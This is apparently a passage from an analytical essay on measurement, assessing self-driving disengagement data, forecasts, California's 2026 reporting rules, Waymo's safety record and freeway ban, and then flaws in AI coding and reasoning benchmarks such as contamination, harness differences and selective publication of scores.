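Waymo and Cruise led the 2020 table and became the first two companies to run driverless taxi services for the public in California. Brad Templeton had already picked out those two on 4brad in February 2019, with Zoox "coming in from behind". His picks held up well, since in 2023 the same three companies ran about three-quarters of the state's self-driving test vehicles.

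The 2020 table also did well on a broader test. At the end of the 2023 reporting year, six companies had permission to test in California without a safety driver, and a seventh, Cruise, had held it until October. One of the seven was Baidu, which had led the 2019 table. The other six were Waymo, Cruise, AutoX, WeRide, Nuro and Zoox, all of which were in the top ten of the 29 companies that reported in 2020. Six names drawn at random from the 29 would all come from the top ten about once in 2,300 tries. At the bottom of the table, 14 companies went less than 100 miles between disengagements, and none of them was running driverless taxis in California by the end of 2023.

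So the figure did separate serious contenders from the rest, as expected when the best result in the table was 61,000 times the worst, a gap too large to come from different ways of counting. But there are two reasons to discount the result. First, some of these companies already had driverless permits when the 2020 figures came out (Waymo had held one since 2018), so the table partly described the present. Second, test miles alone, a much simpler measure, would have done almost as well. Ranked by miles, the same six companies all come in the top eleven, with Cruise and Waymo first and second. Miles show how much money and effort a company is putting in, and readers could add them up without worrying about what counted as a disengagement.

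The table did not help answer harder questions, such as which company would still be operating in five years. Waymo and Cruise were within 5% of each other in 2020, and the comparison increasingly favored Cruise over the next three years.

### How the forecasts turned out

People made plenty of dated forecasts about self-driving cars, and most of the famous ones were much too early.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
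|---|---|---|
| Nissan, 2013 | Self-driving cars on sale by 2020 | None by then |
| BMW, 2016 | Fully automated cars in production by 2021 | None by then |
| Ford, 2016 | Cars without steering wheels in a ride service by 2021 | Never launched |
| Elon Musk, June 2016 | "Complete autonomy" in under two years | Not achieved |
| General Motors, 2017 | A large robotaxi service in 2019 | Cruise opened a small one in 2022 |
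| Elon Musk, April 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | About 1,300 in late 2026 |
| Paul Christiano, 2016 | 60% chance of service in ten US cities by July 2023 | One clear case by then |
| Paul Christiano, July 2023 | Even chance of ten large US cities within about 2.5 years | Ten after about three years |

Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has the longest record. Of 24 dated predictions he made about self-driving Teslas between 2013 and July 2023, 22 failed and two came partly true. In October 2015 he expected full autonomy in about three years. From 2019 on, his forecasts were nearly always for the same year or the next. A forecaster learning from the misses would have moved the date further out. Some of his later predictions have done better. He said a paid service would begin in Austin in June 2025, and it did, although with a Tesla employee in the car. In January 2026 he expected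 Tesla to be in dozens of major cities by the end of the year, a deadline that is now a few weeks away.

The bets made by Christiano, an AI safety researcher, are more informative because he stated probabilities and bet money on them. Early in 2016 he bet at even odds, about a dozen times, that the public would be able to use self-driving ride services in ten American cities by July 2023. He lost every bet, but they count as one mistake because they all depended on the same event. A common way to score such forecasts is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurs, 0 if not), so lower scores are better. His forecast of 60% scores 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. He later thought 30–40% would have been reasonable on the same evidence, which would have scored 0.09 to 0.16. He also said that almost everyone he had talked to,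 including three people who worked on self-driving cars, had been more pessimistic than he was. They were right, so the popular story that all the experts were too optimistic is at least incomplete.

When he conceded, Christiano gave a new median estimate of about two and a half years until the public could hail a self-driving car in ten of the country's 50 largest cities, which points to January 2026. Counting Waymo alone, the tenth city was reached between August and October 2026. The earlier date counts Mesa and San Jose separately, although the Phoenix and Bay Area services cover them. The later date counts each metropolitan area once and leaves out cities with a waiting list. His estimate was therefore six to nine months too optimistic, a small error given that he said he knew only the public announcements. The condition of his original bet, which didn't require the cities to be large,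 was met three years late, when Houston was added in August 2026.

Pessimistic accounts of self-driving cars followed in 2022 and 2023. Oreskovic (2022), in *A long, cold winter is here for self-driving cars*, described an industry that suddenly seemed to have lost its way. ProgramBusiness' *Self-Driving Cars* reported that Anthony Levandowski, a founder of Google's project, had lost faith in the technology. After Cruise's suspension, Marcus repeated a rumor in *I lost my license* that Waymo needed extensive custom work for each small stretch of road, which could make expanding to each new city slow and expensive. He thought an industry-wide winter was likely if Alphabet pulled out. The blog DSHR (2024) wrote that the bubble had burst and the winter had begun.

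They were right about most of the industry. Argo AI and Cruise closed their robotaxi businesses, and nine companies that filed reports for 2024 had stopped testing and left California's program, according to the California DMV. But they were wrong about Waymo, the leader. When Marcus wrote, Waymo had driven about 7.1 million miles without a driver, according to *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues. Waymo passed 200 million less than three years later. It may well spend a lot on each new city, but it opened in about ten in 2026, so the work can't be as slow as the rumor implied.

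Some apparent reversals come from people forecasting different things. According to the forum thread *Dude, where's my self-driving car?*, Chris Urmson once said he was working to make a driver's license unnecessary for his son, then 11. Later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks quoted him as expecting self-driving cars to be integrated over the next 30 to 50 years. The first hope failed, since the son was 20 by 2024 and most Americans his age still had no driverless service. The second forecast is about the whole country's roads, so a taxi service in a dozen or so cities doesn't contradict it.

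Hardly any of these forecasts seem to have relied on disengagements. Nissan set its target before California required companies to report them, and BMW and Ford set theirs when only one round of reports had been published. Musk's company, Tesla, reported 562 self-driven miles in a decade. Christiano had spent 10 to 20 hours on the subject and based his bet partly on the general principle that seven years is a long time. The pessimists of 2022 and 2023 wrote mainly about money and accidents.

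IDTechEx is the clear exception. In March 2022 it called miles per disengagement an important factor in its forecasts of when self-driving technology would emerge. It noted that the top three companies had more than doubled their performance every year since 2015, until growth slowed to 1.5 times in 2021. It called Cruise "certainly one to watch" and described Waymo's year as a regression, while acknowledging that Waymo was still moving toward a commercial service. A later IDTechEx forecast put robotaxi revenue at over $470 billion a year by 2034. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Mixed Messages on MaaS Market Readiness* said California's data supported that forecast, citing more miles, more vehicles and longer distances between disengagements. It is too early to judge the forecast, but the data come from test cars in one state, and revenue will depend at least as much on fares and costs.

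The carmakers might have done better to check their targets against California's disengagement tables. BMW's target year was 2021, but in the year to November 2020 it drove only 122 miles in the state, with three disengagements. Nissan, which had promised cars for sale in 2020, averaged 99 miles between disengagements over 395 miles. That was less than half its average in 2017, when The Robot Report ranked it third in the state. Both companies could test elsewhere, so the figures didn't prove that they would miss their targets, but anyone who still believed those targets had good reason to ask where the companies were testing and how it was going.

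## Use outcome measures once cars drive without a human

When a company takes the safety driver out of its cars, there are no more takeovers to count, but a large fleet drives enough miles to measure how often it crashes. In April 2026 California stopped requiring disengagement reports and replaced them with measures that mostly work for driverless cars too.

### Why California dropped the reports

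California DMV explained that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included routine and precautionary takeovers.

This explanation is slightly odd, because the 2014 definition excluded routine takeovers. The larger problem was that each company decided for itself which takeovers were necessary for safety. A stricter definition might have helped with that.

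The companies had also lobbied for the change, opposing the California DMV's plans to expand disengagement reporting and arguing that other measures were more closely connected to safety. In its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, which accompanied the December 2025 draft, the department accepted their argument that reporting routine takeovers could be burdensome. The companies stood to gain from less paperwork, and some from no longer having to report an embarrassing number. But Zhao and colleagues had criticized the disengagement rate for years on technical grounds, so the decision doesn't rest only on the industry's arguments.

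### What companies report now

The new reports differ between testing and public service.

| Measure | During testing | In a public service |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | Monthly, for cars with a safety driver | Quarterly, only for cars whose driver must be ready to take over |
| Immobilized cars | Monthly, for driverless cars | Quarterly |
| Hard braking | Monthly | No regular report |
| Crashes | By the federal deadlines | By the federal deadlines |
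| Police notices | Within 72 hours of receipt | Within 72 hours of receipt |
| Miles driven | Monthly | Quarterly |

The monthly reports on failures, immobilizations, braking and miles became mandatory only 120 days after the rules took effect, so there is little data yet.

System failures are the closest replacement for disengagements. A company must report each time a safety driver takes over because a malfunction stops the system from driving reliably. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* also requires each report to include the time, the coordinates and an explanation of the cause that a non-technical person can understand. Companies can't leave out a failure based on what their simulations predict would have happened next, a practice that was one reason the old figures were hard to check.

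Someone still has to decide whether there was a malfunction. If a car misjudges a cyclist while its sensors and computers all work, the company could argue that nothing malfunctioned and the driver who took over was just being careful. The DMV could disagree, because the definition includes "degraded" performance, but it would first have to learn about the incident. If companies read the new definition narrowly, the state will mostly get reports of failures that the software detects. In Google's early reports, those failures became rarer much faster than safety takeovers did.

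A car is immobilized when it stops in an active traffic lane with no driver aboard, cannot continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, at the scene or remotely. This definition covers incidents like those in San Francisco, where Cruise's cars blocked intersections without hitting anything. The company must report how long the car was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on rail tracks, and whether other cars from its fleet were stuck within 50 meters.

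A company could reduce this count by having its remote assistants advise a stuck car until it moves. Because advice isn't driving, a car that blocks a lane for ten minutes and then follows an assistant's suggestion may not count as immobilized. However, the form lists a command from a remote assistant as one way to clear the lane, so the DMV may intend to count some of these cases. Getting the cars to pull out of traffic before they stop would be a real improvement, and it would also reduce the count.

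Hard braking has the most exact definition. It counts when the car loses at least 3 meters per second (6.7 miles per hour) while braking harder than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. Braking at that rate, about half the acceleration of gravity, can throw a phone off a seat. The company must also name the object that made the car brake, if there was one, which helps distinguish braking for a child from braking for a shadow.

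Engineers might tune the brakes to stay just under the reporting threshold. A car traveling at 35 miles per hour needs about 15 meters to stop if it brakes at 8 meters per second squared, and about 25 meters at 4.9. The gentler stop would go unreported, but the car would hit anyone standing 20 meters ahead. Such tuning is plausible, since Uber had limited its cars' emergency braking before the crash in Tempe, partly to avoid false alarms. The DMV raised its original threshold because it worried about over-reporting braking that was "responsive and appropriate", but any fixed threshold leaves some incentive to brake too gently.

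Crash reports are harder to manipulate because the other driver, the police and the insurers usually know about the crash too. California requires companies to send it the full report they file with the federal road safety regulator, and will keep requiring it even if the federal government stops. Companies must also store the sensor data from the 30 seconds before each crash for three years. They can still leave things out, as Cruise did in 2023 when it did not tell the federal regulator that its car had dragged the pedestrian.

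Since July 1, 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when they see a self-driving car break a traffic law. These notices can reveal dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash, such as running a red light. Companies have little control over the number of notices, short of avoiding places with many police. But the number depends heavily on how many officers are watching and how much they care, so a fleet will seem worse if its city assigns officers to look for violations.

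Finally, companies must report the miles each car drives, including miles in public service, which the old reports left out. They still don't have to break those miles down by type of road. The state will have the coordinates of each failure and each stuck car, so anyone with the data could map them, but the reports won't include the mileage needed to calculate a rate for downtown streets alone. A company can therefore still improve its overall rates by choosing easier roads.

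### Test miles and the safety case

The requirement to complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one is a weak test of safety. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash shows only that the crash rate is probably no higher than one per 16,700 miles. Average human drivers would drive 50,000 miles without a reported crash about 91% of the time, and Waymo's fleet drives that far in a little over two hours.

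The requirement is more useful for making companies test their cars where they will carry the public, since the miles must come from throughout the intended operating domain. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets the minimum at 500,000 miles per stage for heavy trucks, and some of those miles can come from similar roads in other states. A company that already has a deployment permit must test for 25,000 miles before it adds a new type of road or a new area.

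The companies must also submit a description of their safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the cars don't pose an unreasonable risk. It has to cover five areas:

- functional safety, which concerns what happens when a part fails
- safety of the intended function, which concerns harm the car could do when every part is working
- the safety of the artificial intelligence
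- cybersecurity
- the company's operations, such as maintenance and remote assistance

The second area covers much of what disengagement counts measured poorly. A car that sees every traffic cone and still drives between them is dangerous, even though none of its parts is broken. A good safety case would explain how the company looked for such situations, including ones it had not anticipated, and why it believes those that remain are rare enough. This explanation is more informative than a mileage total because it connects each piece of evidence to a claim.

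Its weakness is that the company writes it. The DMV asks companies to describe their evidence, which can be highly technical and very long, rather than submit all of it. It also dropped a proposal to make companies send an update within 10 business days of any material change. The department can bring in outside experts and ask for more information, so how well it checks companies' claims depends largely on how often it does this.

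### How to compare driverless cars with people

A crash rate, like a disengagement rate, is a count of events divided by an amount of driving. Two crash rates can be compared fairly only if they count the same kinds of crashes over similar driving.

The human crash rate is easy to get wrong when comparing it with Waymo's. Suppose the drivers in a county have 1,000 two-car crashes over 500 million miles. That is two crashes, but four crashed cars, per million miles. Waymo's count goes up by one whenever one of its cars is in a crash, so the fair comparison is with four. Using two would make human drivers look twice as safe as they are.

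The human driving should then come from the same places as the robotaxi driving. National averages include empty rural roads, where injury crashes per mile are less common than in cities, so a robotaxi compared with the national average would look worse than it should. Even the average for the right city can mislead, because robotaxis spend much of their time in busy districts. In *Dynamic Benchmarks*, Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), who worked at Waymo, weighted human crash rates by where Waymo's cars drove. This raised the human rate in San Francisco by between 10% and 47%, depending on the severity of the crash. In Los Angeles, the change ranged from a 7% decrease to a 34% increase. The correction tends to favor Waymo, but it is reasonable because it compares driving in the same places.

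Police records also miss many human crashes. The federal road safety regulator's report *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019* (Blincoe and colleagues, 2023) estimates that police never hear about 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of crashes that injure someone. A company running driverless cars has to report even fairly minor crashes, so an uncorrected comparison would count nearly all of its crashes but only some of the human ones.

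Researchers deal with the rest of the problem by sorting crashes by severity. The broadest class usually includes any crash with a reported injury, even a sore neck. A narrower class includes crashes in which an airbag inflated, so nobody has to judge whether a person was hurt. The narrowest covers serious injuries and deaths, which police rarely miss. The narrow classes are more reliable and matter more, but they contain fewer crashes, so luck affects the results more.

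### Waymo's record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver. The company reports that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse. If those figures are right, human drivers have between five and six times as many injury crashes per mile on those roads as Waymo's cars do.

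The method has been through peer review at several stages. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues studied Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles and found about 80% fewer injury crashes than with human drivers. Their 2025 study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, found 85% fewer serious crashes (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%). It also divided crashes into 11 types, such as intersection or pedestrian collisions, and found no type in which Waymo was clearly worse than people.

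The range is that wide because there was still little data on serious crashes after 56.7 million miles. There is much more now. If human drivers had a serious crash every 5 million miles on these roads, they would have 54 in 270 million miles, and a reduction of about 95% would leave Waymo with three. Even with so few crashes, the 95% range for the reduction would be 84% to 99%, so luck could not explain the whole difference.

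The conclusion doesn't depend on the estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police. If police heard about every injury crash, the 82% reduction would shrink to about 74%.

**Waymo supplies the data.** It counts its own miles and files its own crash reports, and its employees wrote the peer-reviewed studies. Reviewers can check the method, but not necessarily whether any crashes are missing. Still, Waymo would have had to hide more than four out of five injury crashes to make a human-level record look 82% better. That is very hard to believe, because each of those crashes involved an injured person who could call a lawyer. Waymo could have classified a smaller number of crashes in its own favor, which could change the figure by a few percentage points.

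Insurance claims offer a partial check because people outside the company file them. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo et al., 2024) compared Waymo's claims over 25.3 million miles with those of human drivers insured by Swiss Re. Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for injuries, while human drivers would have had about 78 and 26 over the same distance. Some of the researchers worked for Waymo, so the study isn't fully independent.

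The same study addresses another objection, that the average human driver has an older car without modern safety features. Compared only with drivers of recent models, Waymo still had 90% fewer injury claims. Those drivers include drunk, tired and distracted ones. That seems right for judging whether robotaxis would make the roads safer than they are now, but a passenger choosing between Waymo and a sober taxi driver would want a different comparison.

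**The software keeps changing.** The 270 million miles were driven on many software versions, some of them years old. In Waymo's favor, the reduction in injury crashes was about the same after 7.1 million miles as after 270 million, and about 100 million of the 270 million miles date from the first half of 2026. But a bad update would barely change the overall figure at first. If the cars had been as dangerous as human drivers for the last 10 million miles, or two and a half weeks of driving, the 82% reduction would have fallen only to about 79%. Judging how safe the cars are today requires separate figures for the latest quarter.

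It is too early to tell whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers, because at the national rate humans would cause only about three deaths in 270 million miles. The peer-reviewed studies also leave out freeways, where Waymo's cars soon had problems.

### The freeway order of November 2026

By the fall of 2026 Waymo was driving on freeways in five of its 13 operating areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Its cars had already driven into closed construction zones several times that spring. After incidents on May 18, Waymo paused its freeway rides, and the DMV imposed restrictions. In June Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars to fix the problem. A recall of self-driving cars usually means a software update, so the cars don't have to go back to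 a garage.

The problem recurred despite the fix. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that on November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Around the same time, another Waymo car on Interstate 280 appeared to try to get past a traffic break, in which highway patrol officers drive slowly in front of traffic to hold it back. A driver filmed it, and the video spread widely.

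The DMV then barred Waymo from running cars without a driver on the state's freeways. A department spokesman told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that Waymo's freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering zones where people were working.

Despite some confusion about the date, this order dates from November 11, and the DMV announced it six days later. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, calls the ban a Tuesday announcement, which would be November 17, the day many reports appeared. But she also describes a DMV email that gives November 11 as the day the restrictions took effect. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, likewise reports that the DMV changed Waymo's permit on November 11.

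The California DMV's freeway restriction applied to Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing, but Waymo could keep driving on other roads, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo also paused freeway driving in every other market, where California had no authority. The California halt was Waymo's second to freeway rides in the state that year.

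Waymo pointed out that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and the cars hit nothing. Under the 2026 rules, a condition can still be an imminent hazard if there is a substantial likelihood of severe injury should the driving continue while officials investigate. Waymo can ask for a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days, but the order stays in force in the meantime. To get the order lifted, Waymo has to show that it has corrected the problem.

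On balance, the DMV's order seems reasonable. The DMV had evidence that a specific danger had returned after Waymo had tried to remove it, and the people at risk were workers on foot beside fast traffic. The order covered only the roads where the problem occurred, whereas Cruise had lost all of its driverless permits in 2023. Sending freeway trips back to human drivers might cause more injuries than it prevents if Waymo's cars are as much safer than people on freeways as they are on city streets, but nobody had published a comparison that established this.

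The incidents weren't crashes, so they would not have affected Waymo's crash rate. Even if one of the cars on Route 101 had severely injured a worker, Waymo's comparison with human drivers would barely have changed. In the earlier example, Waymo had three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 54, which is 94% fewer. With a fourth, it would have had 93% fewer.

The incidents might not have appeared in the new reports either. If a car drives into a construction zone and out again without hitting anything, there is no collision or immobilization to report. With no one in the driver's seat, there is no takeover to report as a system failure, and companies don't regularly report hard braking in public service. That leaves the police notice, which requires an officer to see the incident. The DMV can demand information about incidents it hears of in other ways, but someone has to notice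 them first.

Testing before deployment probably wouldn't have caught the problem either. That spring's incidents came roughly once every 2.7 million miles overall. Even if they were ten times as common on freeways, a company that drove the required 25,000 miles before adding freeways would have had only about a 9% chance of seeing one.

A good average can therefore hide one failure that keeps happening. This is a particular risk with a fleet because all the cars run much the same software. When one person misreads a row of cones, the next driver will usually get it right, but three Waymo cars made the same mistake at the same closure. Besides the overall crash rate, a reader should ask the company which dangerous mistakes its cars have repeated, including those that hurt nobody, and which have happened again since the company said it had fixed them.

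## Apply the same checks to AI benchmarks

A benchmark score has the same structure as a disengagement rate. Someone defines an event, such as fixing a software bug, counts how often an AI model does it, and divides by the number of tasks the model attempted. The score is also a proxy measure, because most readers care more about what the model can do at work than about the test. Benchmarks have a big advantage over test drives because the tasks stay the same, so other people can rerun them and look for errors. Several of the problems below were found this way.

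### What counts as a success

The Decoder notes that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI regularly cited SWE-bench Verified to show how well their models could program. The benchmark consists of 500 problems reported in 12 open-source software projects. A model gets the project's code and a description of the problem, edits the code, and succeeds if the result passes a set of automatic tests. 93 software developers vetted the problems, with three people checking each one, according to *SWE-bench Verified*, a guide by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

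In a real project, the maintainers, who are responsible for the code, would then read the change and decide whether to merge it into the official version. They might reject code that works but is hard to follow or duplicates existing code. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 changes written by AI. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. By that standard, a model that scores 60% would produce an acceptable fix for only about 30% of the problems.

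The changes came from AI agents (models that can take actions such as running code) dating from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer agents may do better. METR also points out that the agents had a single attempt, while a human developer would revise the code after hearing the maintainer's objections. So the agents might have written acceptable code with some feedback, but the score overstated how often they did so without it.

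Automatic tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) described an audit of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models had often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had serious faults, such as a test that required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. Those 82 problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that wrote good code every time might have scored only about 84%. In another review of coding tests, OpenAI attributed such faults to the fact that developers had written the tests to check one specific change, often after a long discussion, and had no reason to make them accept every other correct solution.

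The coding company Cognition designed its FrontierCode benchmark to measure something closer to what a maintainer wants. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks and grading rules for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task, according to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*. The rules cover whether the code works, its style and scope, and the quality of the model's own tests. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a harder version with deliberately informal requests. For example, a user might report a bug in one place that also exists in another, and a thorough programmer would fix both.

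The best model in that release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. The score is a weighted total of many graded items, not the share of changes that maintainers would merge. A change that breaks any essential rule gets zero, and the others get partial or full credit. Since no change can earn more than 100%, at least 45.5% of the changes must have met every essential rule if all tasks count equally, though some of those will still have had lesser flaws.

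Cognition's standard is also stricter than the one the projects applied. In 80% of the tasks, its reference solution differs from the change the project merged. In one case, an automated check found a security hole in the merged code. This strictness helps find weaknesses in AI code, but an AI can score low even if its code is as good as much of what people contribute.

### Which tasks, and how many

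Terminal-Bench tests whether models can do jobs by typing commands into a computer. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) compares its own coding model, SWE-2, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on two versions of it. SWE-2 scored slightly higher on version 2.1 (92.8% to 91.4%), but Fable 5.1 scored about twice as high on version 4 (55.8% to 27.3%).

Anyone who had seen only the first pair of scores would have called the models equal. Fable 5.1 would lead by 1.6 points on a test with nine easier tasks for every harder one, and by 13.6 points on a test with equal numbers of each. No single mix of tasks is correct, just as no single mix of freeway and downtown miles is, because the choice depends on what work the reader has in mind.

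The same applies to indexes that combine many benchmarks. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the Epoch Capabilities Index with 166 points to Fable 5.1's 164. But Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 when only the software tests counted. A company choosing a model for programming would have done better to use the software scores than the overall ranking.

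The research firm SemiAnalysis is unusually open about how it chose the tasks for its GDPx benchmark. The 206 tasks come from fields where its researchers expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading, and deliberately leave out government and real estate. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that choosing fields by their share of the economy would be a mistake because AI's impact is so uneven. Choosing fields by expected impact is a sensible way to follow the leading models, but it would be a poor way to estimate how much of all office work AI can do. GPT-6.2 Astra's first place on GDPx therefore doesn't show how much of that work AI can do.

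Benchmarks often come with no explanation of why their tasks represent the ability they are named for. This is a problem of construct validity, the psychologists' term for how well a test measures what it claims to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading machine learning and language processing conferences. About half tried to measure something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without clearly defining it. Roughly a quarter relied on tasks that were convenient to obtain, such as questions from existing exams.

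An exam that tests people fairly can be misleading when given to a model. If students aren't allowed calculators, examiners will choose numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on those questions is then weak evidence of how well it handles awkward numbers, which could be where it makes mistakes.

The same review found that only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical methods to compare models. Small leads can easily be due to luck. Cognition advertised SWE-2 as within one point of Fable 5.1 on the main part of FrontierCode 1.1, where SWE-2 scored 50.0% and Fable 5.1 scored 50.9%. That part contains 100 tasks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. If each task were graded only as pass or fail, the 95% range for either score would be about 10 points each way. Partial credit and giving both models the same test narrow the range, but a 0.9-point difference is still too small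 to be a reason to choose one model over the other.

### The same model with a different setup

A model's score also depends on its harness, the software around it that determines which tools it can use and what it remembers. The clearest case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games without instructions, where the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with one harness and 70.3% with another, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

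The lower score came from the standard harness, which gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The higher score came from a harness with features designed by the model's developer, which preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and summarize the history when it gets too long. The Decoder reports that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8% in an official test that discarded its reasoning after each action.

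OpenAI objected that it trains its models to keep their reasoning, and that they do so in its products. ARC Prize replied that fair comparisons need a standard setup without any company's special features. Both arguments are right. Somebody deciding whether to use GPT-6.2 Astra should care about the setup they will actually get, but comparing models from different companies requires the same setup for each, so ARC Prize reports the two kinds of result separately.

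Comparing scores from different harnesses can give the wrong winner. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard harness. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored almost nine points lower on that harness, but it would seem far ahead if we compared Fable's 79% with the 100% Astra scored on a different one.

A good harness can also hide differences between models. Strands Agents, which makes harnesses, reported a score of 99.95% using its own harness with Claude Opus 5, an older model with an official score of 30.16%. The company was promoting its product, and the result is much weaker evidence if it came from the public practice games, which a developer can study, rather than the hidden ones. But if a much weaker model can get a near-perfect score with a good enough harness, a perfect score doesn't show which model is best.

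Changes of harness can create a false trend as well. In February 2026 Epoch AI improved its setup for SWE-bench Verified, and scores rose significantly with no change in the models. Had Epoch simply added the new results to its old chart, part of the apparent progress would have been its own engineering. It avoided this by testing key models again and leaving the old results out of its default chart. Companies are often less careful. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, complains that they publish coding scores with very little information about the harness, the prompts or the tools. (In tests for dangerous capabilities, a weak setup is a more serious fault, because it can make a model look safer than it is.)

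### Who gains from the score

AI companies usually publish scores when they are trying to sell a new model, and the first reports appear before others have had much time to test it. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, called the results "potentially industry-changing" less than an hour after the announcement. A company can raise a model's scores more than its usefulness, mainly by training on test material or publishing only the best results.

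Training on test material can happen by accident. The problems in SWE-bench Verified come from public websites that also contain the human-written solutions, and companies train their models on large amounts of public text. In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI questioned models from three companies, including OpenAI itself, and found that each could reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions. A model that remembers the answer will pass the test whether or not it could fix a new bug. Epoch AI deletes the later history of each project so that a model can't look up the fix during the test, but a model can still use a fix it memorized in training.

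Together with the faulty tests, this led OpenAI to stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommend that other developers stop too. The best score at the time, 80.9%, belonged to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, so the timing may remind readers of Waymo, which rejected disengagements as its lead was shrinking. But OpenAI had better grounds than a company that merely calls a measure misleading, because it named specific faults that others could check and reported that its own models had memorized answers too. Epoch AI, which has nothing to gain from OpenAI's ranking, now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch has also begun an initiative to audit benchmarks, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

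Developers can also train a model on tasks that resemble a benchmark without using the benchmark itself. This is harder to judge because practice on realistic problems may produce real skill. One way to check whether it did is to give the model a new test. Cognition reported the following scores when it introduced FrontierCode 2.0, and the last column shows how much of its old score each model lost.

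| Model | Old version (1.1) | New version (2.0) | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | about a sixth |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | a fifth |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | just over half |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | two-fifths |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | just under half |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | three-fifths |

The score of Cognition's own SWE-2 fell by more than half, taking it from third place to sixth among the eight models tested. Companies rarely publish a new measure that makes their own product look so much worse, so these results deserve some extra trust. Cognition may have tuned SWE-2 to the old test, but the drop alone doesn't establish that.

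The last row makes that less likely. Cognition built SWE-2 by further training Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. That training added 5.8 points on the old benchmark and 6.2 on the new one, so the gains seem to have carried over. Kimi K3 already had the weakness on harder tasks. Its developer may have trained it too narrowly, or it may be a less capable model whose limits the old benchmark didn't reveal.

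Selective publication is easier to demonstrate. On Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking site, visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that a few large companies could test many versions of a model privately and then publish the rating of whichever one they chose. Meta privately tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

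Choosing the best of many results raises a score even if every version is equally good. If chance typically moved a rating by 10 points in either direction, the highest of 27 identical models would come out about 20 points too high on average. To test how large chance differences could be, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, which received ratings 17 points apart. New votes after a release should gradually remove the effect of luck. But a company with 27 versions can also pick the one whose style most appeals to the site's voters, and new votes would not remove that advantage.

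This happened with Llama 4. Meta's entry reached second place in April 2025, but it was an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version Meta released to the public ranked 32nd when the site added it.

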